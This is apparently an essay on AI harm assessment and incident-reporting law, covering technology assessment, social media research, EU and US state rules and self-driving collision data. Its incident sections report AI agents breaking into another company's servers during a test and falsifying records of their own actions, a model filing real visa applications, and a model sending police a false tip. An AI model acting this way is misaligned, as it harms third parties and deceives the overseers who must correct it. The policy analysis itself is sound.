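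The model is often the easiest part of an AI deployment to reverse. OpenAI took about a day to restore an older version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The changes people make around a model are much harder to reverse. A hospital whose doctors no longer practise without AI cannot retrain them in a day, and an employer that has dismissed its recruiters cannot quickly go back to reading applications by hand. Collingridge would advise having some doctors keep practising without AI and keeping some recruiters employed, at least until the effects are clearer.

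Maintaining an alternative costs money, and a hospital that pays for a backup it never needs has less to spend on patients. Keeping options open also doesn't help people who have already died or lost years of work. The advice is most useful when the alternative is cheap to maintain and would take years to rebuild.

### Constructive and real-time assessment

Later researchers tried to bring assessment closer to the people who design technology. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed from the 1980s, involves users and other affected people while designers can still change the product. *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (Johan Schot and Arie Rip, 1997) describes several ways to do this, including trying a technology in a small, protected setting before it spreads.

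David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz went further in *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), proposing that social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers from the start. The social scientists would study comparable past technologies, map current research, track public opinion, and help the researchers reconsider their choices as they work.

These methods avoid the Office's long wait between question and answer, and they could suit software that changes every few weeks. For example, a group of teachers and parents could try each new version of a school chatbot, and its makers could act on their complaints within days. But a small trial cannot reveal what happens when millions of people use the same model. It is also hard to show that either method has made a technology safer, because nobody sees the product that designers would have built without it. The researchers also need the developer's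 permission, which gives the developer some control over what they study, as with METR's investigation at OpenAI.

### What assessment adds to incident reports

People file incident reports only when they suspect a harm, and the German drivers who overpaid for petrol didn't suspect one. Assessors can instead start by listing the groups a technology might affect, including people who never use it, and then look for data on each group.

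A technology assessment can also look for indirect effects. A report about a chatbot in schools would describe a bad answer, while an assessment could examine whether teachers set less written work, whether pupils who cannot afford the better version fall behind, and what happens to textbook publishers. The Office was not always good at this. A later report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, criticised it for missing effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact.

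The third advantage is timing, because assessors who study a technology before it spreads can decide which baselines to collect, such as doctors' skills before a hospital installs AI. The 1972 Act made this part of the Office's job by requiring it to identify gaps in data. A baseline is useful even if every forecast in the study is wrong, because researchers can use it to measure effects nobody predicted.

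An assessment office can also have legal powers that outside researchers lack. The Office's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. A similar body could demand a chatbot company's figures on how many teenagers use its product at night, which an incident database would include only if someone volunteered them.

### An 18-month study of a model that changes every 38 days

The models behind ordinary ChatGPT conversations changed every 38 days on average in 2026. At that pace they would change about 14 times during an 18-month study, so a finding about how often one version flatters its users would be out of date by the time Congress read it.

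Findings about how people use AI, and about the institutions around it, should last longer:

| Question | What would make the answer out of date |
|---|---|
| How often does this chatbot agree with a user's delusion? | A new model version |
| Do teenagers tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else? | A change in teenagers' habits |
| Can a rejected job applicant get a person to review the decision? | A change in the law or in employers' practice |

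The 1982 study fits this pattern. It gave the wrong date for the peak in mail, but its question about how to fund the postal service stayed relevant through several generations of computers.

But uses of AI can also change quickly. Public tools for AI agents multiplied within about a year, so an 18-month assessment of chatbots that only answer questions could have missed agents almost entirely. Advice about a particular use can also depend on the model. For example, whether schools should let pupils discuss their mental health with a chatbot depends partly on how often it gives dangerous replies.

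A workable compromise would be to combine a slow study of the institution with frequent tests of the model. An assessment could recommend that schools allow such conversations only while the rate of dangerous replies stays below a set limit. Monitors would then measure each new version against that limit, so the assessment would not need rewriting every 38 days.

### What happened with social media

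Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (*Science*, 2025) that research on digital harms is generally too slow. As the University of Cambridge summarises it, they describe a cycle that begins when technology companies do too little safety research. The job falls to outside scientists, who lack money and data and cannot produce good evidence of cause and effect in time. Governments then struggle to regulate, so companies have little reason to do more research.

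Social media is their main precedent. Britain's chief medical officers reported in 2019 that they did not have enough evidence to say whether screens and social media harmed young people. Six years later, Orben led a team of 14 British academics who re-examined the question in the UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025). They found that adolescents who spent more time on social media reported slightly worse mental health, but still could not say whether social media was the cause. Unhappy teenagers might use it more, or something else, such as poverty, might explain both.

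The research was weak as well as inconclusive. Only one of the seven systematic reviews the team examined was high quality. The team found no experiment that had asked healthy adolescents to cut down on social media and then measured their mental health. It also found no reviews on the effects of time spent with AI chatbots.

Meanwhile, the comparison group was shrinking. The share of British 12- to 15-year-olds with their own smartphone rose from 69% in 2015 to 96% in the most recent survey. A teenager who gives up social media for an experiment still has friends who organise their lives on it, so the experiment cannot recreate a childhood without social media.

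Researchers also struggled to get data from the companies. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, technology companies took years to give a British coroner's court data about her final months online, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. Because each user sees different content, nobody could reconstruct her experience by opening another account. A person's experience with a chatbot that remembers its users can't be reconstructed that way either.

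The British team suggested that, to get better evidence, regulators could consider requiring companies to measure outcomes such as mood in the experiments they already run frequently on their users, and to share the combined results. OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 measured whether users liked the new model. Under such a rule, OpenAI might also have had to measure whether they felt better or worse.

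### Acting on weaker evidence

Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence". A panel of experts, affected people or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing remedies before anyone has proved that the technology causes harm. If a company obstructed research or concealed its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence.

They also want public registries of harms, and a "bad if true" list of possible harms that would deserve attention if real. As Consumer Reports describes it, a harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. A listed harm resembles a signal in drug safety, and the registries would have the same problems of missing reports and stimulated reporting.

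The main objection is that officials may act on evidence that does not support the action. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared advice on social media and adolescent health from three US bodies. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access further. The National Academies found that the research did not show harm across the population and warned against "overreaching the data". Less than 1% of the research papers they cited overlapped. Part of this must be due to length, since the National Academies' report had 287 pages and the Surgeon General's had 25. But a policymaker who read only one report would have come away with a very different impression from one who read only the other.

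Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence may fail, cause new harms, or damage trust in science. A ban on companion chatbots, for example, might protect some teenagers but leave others with nobody to talk to.

Much of this objection applies more to permanent rules than to tests. Suppose officials suspect, on weak evidence, that chatbots make lonely teenagers more dependent by messaging them unprompted. A company could switch off these messages for a random half of its new teenage users for two months. This would cost little, be easy to reverse, and supply the missing evidence. A permanent ban would need a stronger case, because it would also affect teenagers whom the messages help and would leave no comparison group.

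The rule about uncooperative companies is harder to defend. Hiding data does not make a product more dangerous, so a company's secrecy is a poor reason to believe a harm is real. A better response is to make the company pay for a test, or to give investigators the power to demand the data. Without some penalty, companies would benefit from keeping the evidence weak.

### Faster reports and a possible new office

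The International AI Safety Report is an attempt at quicker assessment. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Like the Office, it does not recommend policies. The first full report came out in January 2025, and the second, to which more than 100 experts contributed, came out in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

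The two updates came about six weeks apart, which is close to ChatGPT's 38 days. But the first mainly covered what AI could do and the second mainly covered safeguards, so neither subject got an update every six weeks. The report also summarises existing research, so publishing more often does not help where nobody has done the research, as with the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers. The report carries no power to subpoena a company or order a hospital to record a baseline.

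Five members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year.

The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about lateness, but it only leaves time to summarise what experts already know. Anyone who joined for a year would also leave before they could finish a study of average length for the old Office. The new office would therefore need permanent staff for long studies, and some protection for their time. Otherwise, short requests would take up the time needed for slower questions, such as what a generation of pupils has stopped learning.

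The bill specifies no funding. Will reports that the most recent request to revive the Office was for $6 million, less than a fifth of its final full-year budget, adjusted for inflation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office also has to give members of Congress a reason to keep bringing it questions.

Earlier bills of this kind failed, and this one expires if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. But Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the old Office, with its subpoena power, by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council.

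## Incident-reporting laws and the harms they leave out

Incident-reporting laws require companies to report when something goes wrong, whereas an assessment office has to choose what to study. The European Union (EU) and California already have such laws for AI, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test.

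### The main rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 15 days, or less for the worst incidents | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
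| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Both EU articles concern "serious incidents", defined as those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

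Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use, so this duty doesn't depend on anyone noticing an incident. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The state laws use a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyse in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It covers four situations:

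- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

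California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require the model version or the number of users. The public cannot request the reports, but the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027.

New York will ask for the same few details, according to IRMI. But the RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York may be able to ask for more without passing another law.

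### A separate count for companion chatbots

Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their safeguards. The office will publish the data.

This is one of the few duties that apply even if no one has been hurt. But the count measures how often a safeguard operated, not how often the chatbot did harm. It could rise because more users were in distress or because the operator got better at detecting distress. The law also doesn't require operators to report their number of users, so outsiders can't turn the count into a rate.

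### The federal process

The White House began to act in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. Its statement specified no penalties for companies that fail to comply, as Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

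A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, is now designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. NIST and two security agencies have published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. These define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies also want reports of near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

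### How the rules applied to the July 2026 case

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but California did not require OpenAI to report it. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth category of reportable incident, deception, could have applied.

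Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July and doubted that the attack met all its conditions. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to complete their task. The condition that the deception occur outside a test designed to provoke it was arguably met, because the agents were taking a hacking test. The hardest condition to satisfy was the last, that the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

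The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke, when METR's report of 26 August described agents that had put false entries in the records of their own actions. This evidence still would not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company may need a full investigation to answer such questions, while an incident report is meant to alert the state that an investigation may be needed.

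OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta write that it is unclear whether the AI Act required this, since the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The EU's AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

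The July attack would easily meet the federal definition of a control incident, but following the practices is voluntary. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The state could sue without a mandatory report because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

California's deadline also limits reporting delays less than it appears to, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If a 15-day rule had applied, Anthropic could have met it even though the police learned of the error more than two months after receiving the tip.

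### Small harms to many people

A damage threshold applied to each incident can miss small losses that add up to a very large total. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot give bad financial advice that costs each of 500 million users $4. The total is $2 billion, twice California's damage threshold, but nobody has lost enough to think of reporting it. A lawyer could argue that the update was a single incident, but California's definition of catastrophic risk would still not cover bad financial advice. It covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control.

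The same gap exists for deaths. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 towns, each would be a separate event, far below the threshold of 50 people. The EU's definition handles this case better because one death is enough, but somebody must still connect that death to the chatbot.

The rules would probably not have required a report of these harms either, even if all of them had been in force in the places concerned:

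| Harm | Why a report would probably not be due |
|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o in April 2025 | No single reply was serious, and OpenAI had no count of any injuries that followed |
| Job applicants whom many employers reject | Each rejection may be lawful |
| Doctors finding fewer adenomas without AI | The software was switched off, so it had not malfunctioned |
| Higher petrol prices in Germany | Pricing software is neither a general-purpose model nor on the EU's high-risk list |

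Article 72 could reveal some of these harms, because a maker that analyses its product's results may find a pattern that no customer has reported. For example, a hiring-software vendor could see that its product was rejecting the same people at one client after another. But the article doesn't require makers to publish what they find, and it applies only to high-risk systems, which normally excludes general-purpose chatbots.

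A law could instead require a report when a rate changes. For example, a chatbot company might have to notify a regulator whenever the share of replies that endorse a delusion doubled between model versions. This would catch a harm spread thinly across millions of users, but only if someone was measuring it. It would not help with a harm that no single company can see, such as rising prices across a whole market.

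### What California's self-driving car data reveal

California already collects data on both incidents and exposure for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. Companies that test them on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days, however minor, and their total miles each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to check how accurately news stories reflect what happened.

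The news data came from the AI Incident Database, which held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. From 2019 on, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The monthly correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the news data by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

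The team then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using each set of data separately. The two sets gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A search for lasting changes in the number of incidents found five in the collision reports. The news data showed only two of these, missing the changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

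The mismatch arises partly because the news incidents include events outside California and crashes of Teslas supervised by a human driver, while the collision reports cover only companies testing in the state. The database also averaged less than one incident a month, so random variation would weaken the correlation even if journalists picked collisions fairly. The comparison is still strong evidence that an analyst couldn't use these news stories to track collisions month by month.

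News incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, longer than four of ChatGPT's model versions lasted on average in 2026. A few very late cases account for much of that average. The team's fitted curve has a median delay of about 17 days. An analyst looking at recent months would therefore see most, but not all, of the incidents that will eventually become known.

Accounting for mileage can also change how a trend looks. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of news incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the rate was based on news incidents, which the team had just shown track collisions poorly. Collisions per mile would be a better measure.

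The statistical methods could not recover the real pattern from news stories, so the team proposes that expert panels judge which phase a harm has reached, as public health agencies do when they have incomplete data on an epidemic. For example, an expert who knows that a company has just launched in a new city might expect more crashes without assuming that its cars have become less safe.

The team tried this by reasoning through the news reports themselves rather than convening a panel. They identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen the collision data, so this is a weak test of whether experts could do the same for an unfamiliar harm. In a fair test, a panel would commit to its judgements before seeing the official figures.

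California's system works because a collision is easy to recognise and miles are easy to count. An equivalent for chatbots would need an agreed list of harmful events, but many harms that develop slowly involve no single event that could be listed.

### Proposals for better reporting

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose two tiers of incident reporting in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), after reviewing reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and other companies could report lesser ones voluntarily. Agencies would review the list regularly and expand it as they gained experience. Where possible, reports would go to existing systems, so the FDA would still receive reports of faults in medical devices.

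GovAI, a research organisation, wants a broader reporting duty from the start. Its proposals would cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to identify which agent took which action. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and companies would have to fix the causes and share the lessons.

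These proposals conflict less than they seem to. California's law is narrow, as Gailmard and colleagues recommend, but it mostly requires that someone has already been hurt. The list of severe events that Gailmard and colleagues propose includes security breaches and emergent malicious behaviour, so it would probably have covered the July attack. The more important change is to drop the injury requirement, which a legislature could do while keeping the list short. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

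The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, objects to how the laws determine which developers they cover. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and New York's law also relies on the resources used in training. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the danger of an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The maker of such a model may never learn of an attack, so Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain. They also want common standards for describing incidents and rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

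Most of these changes would still produce reports of events. They would help regulators learn about an escaped agent, but not about a slight fall in doctors' skills. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports and submit them periodically. This approach could be adapted to slow harms if the reports also included rates, model versions and numbers of users.

### Burden, liability and too many reports

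Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state laws could create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups cannot afford to follow (Fortune, 2025). The objection is weak against SB 53's reporting duty, which requires a short statement from the few companies that train the largest models. The law also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. The objection would be much stronger against the Citizens and Technology Lab's plan, which could cover thousands of small firms that build agents. Matias and Zhang recognise this problem and propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

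Companies may also fear that an honest report will be used against them. As Hoefer explains, a report on what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would help prevent the next incident, but it would also help someone suing the company. Aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report safety problems to a programme run by NASA in return for some protection from the aviation regulator's penalties. GovAI proposes trying a similar safe harbour for AI developers.

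Legal protection for companies that report incidents could go too far if it let them escape responsibility for a serious harm by reporting it first. A legislature could bar courts from using the report as evidence but still allow victims to sue over the event using other evidence. Regulators would get more candid reports, and companies would still have a financial reason to prevent harm.

Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague or very broad reporting duties would give agencies too many trivial reports to handle. If OpenAI had to file a report on each of the about 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and an official spent one minute reading each report, the agency would need 500 full-time staff for ChatGPT alone. If OpenAI instead reported a weekly figure for each model version, with the number of users and the detector's error rate, one analyst could read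 the report in a few minutes. The agency could then ask for individual cases when the figure changed.
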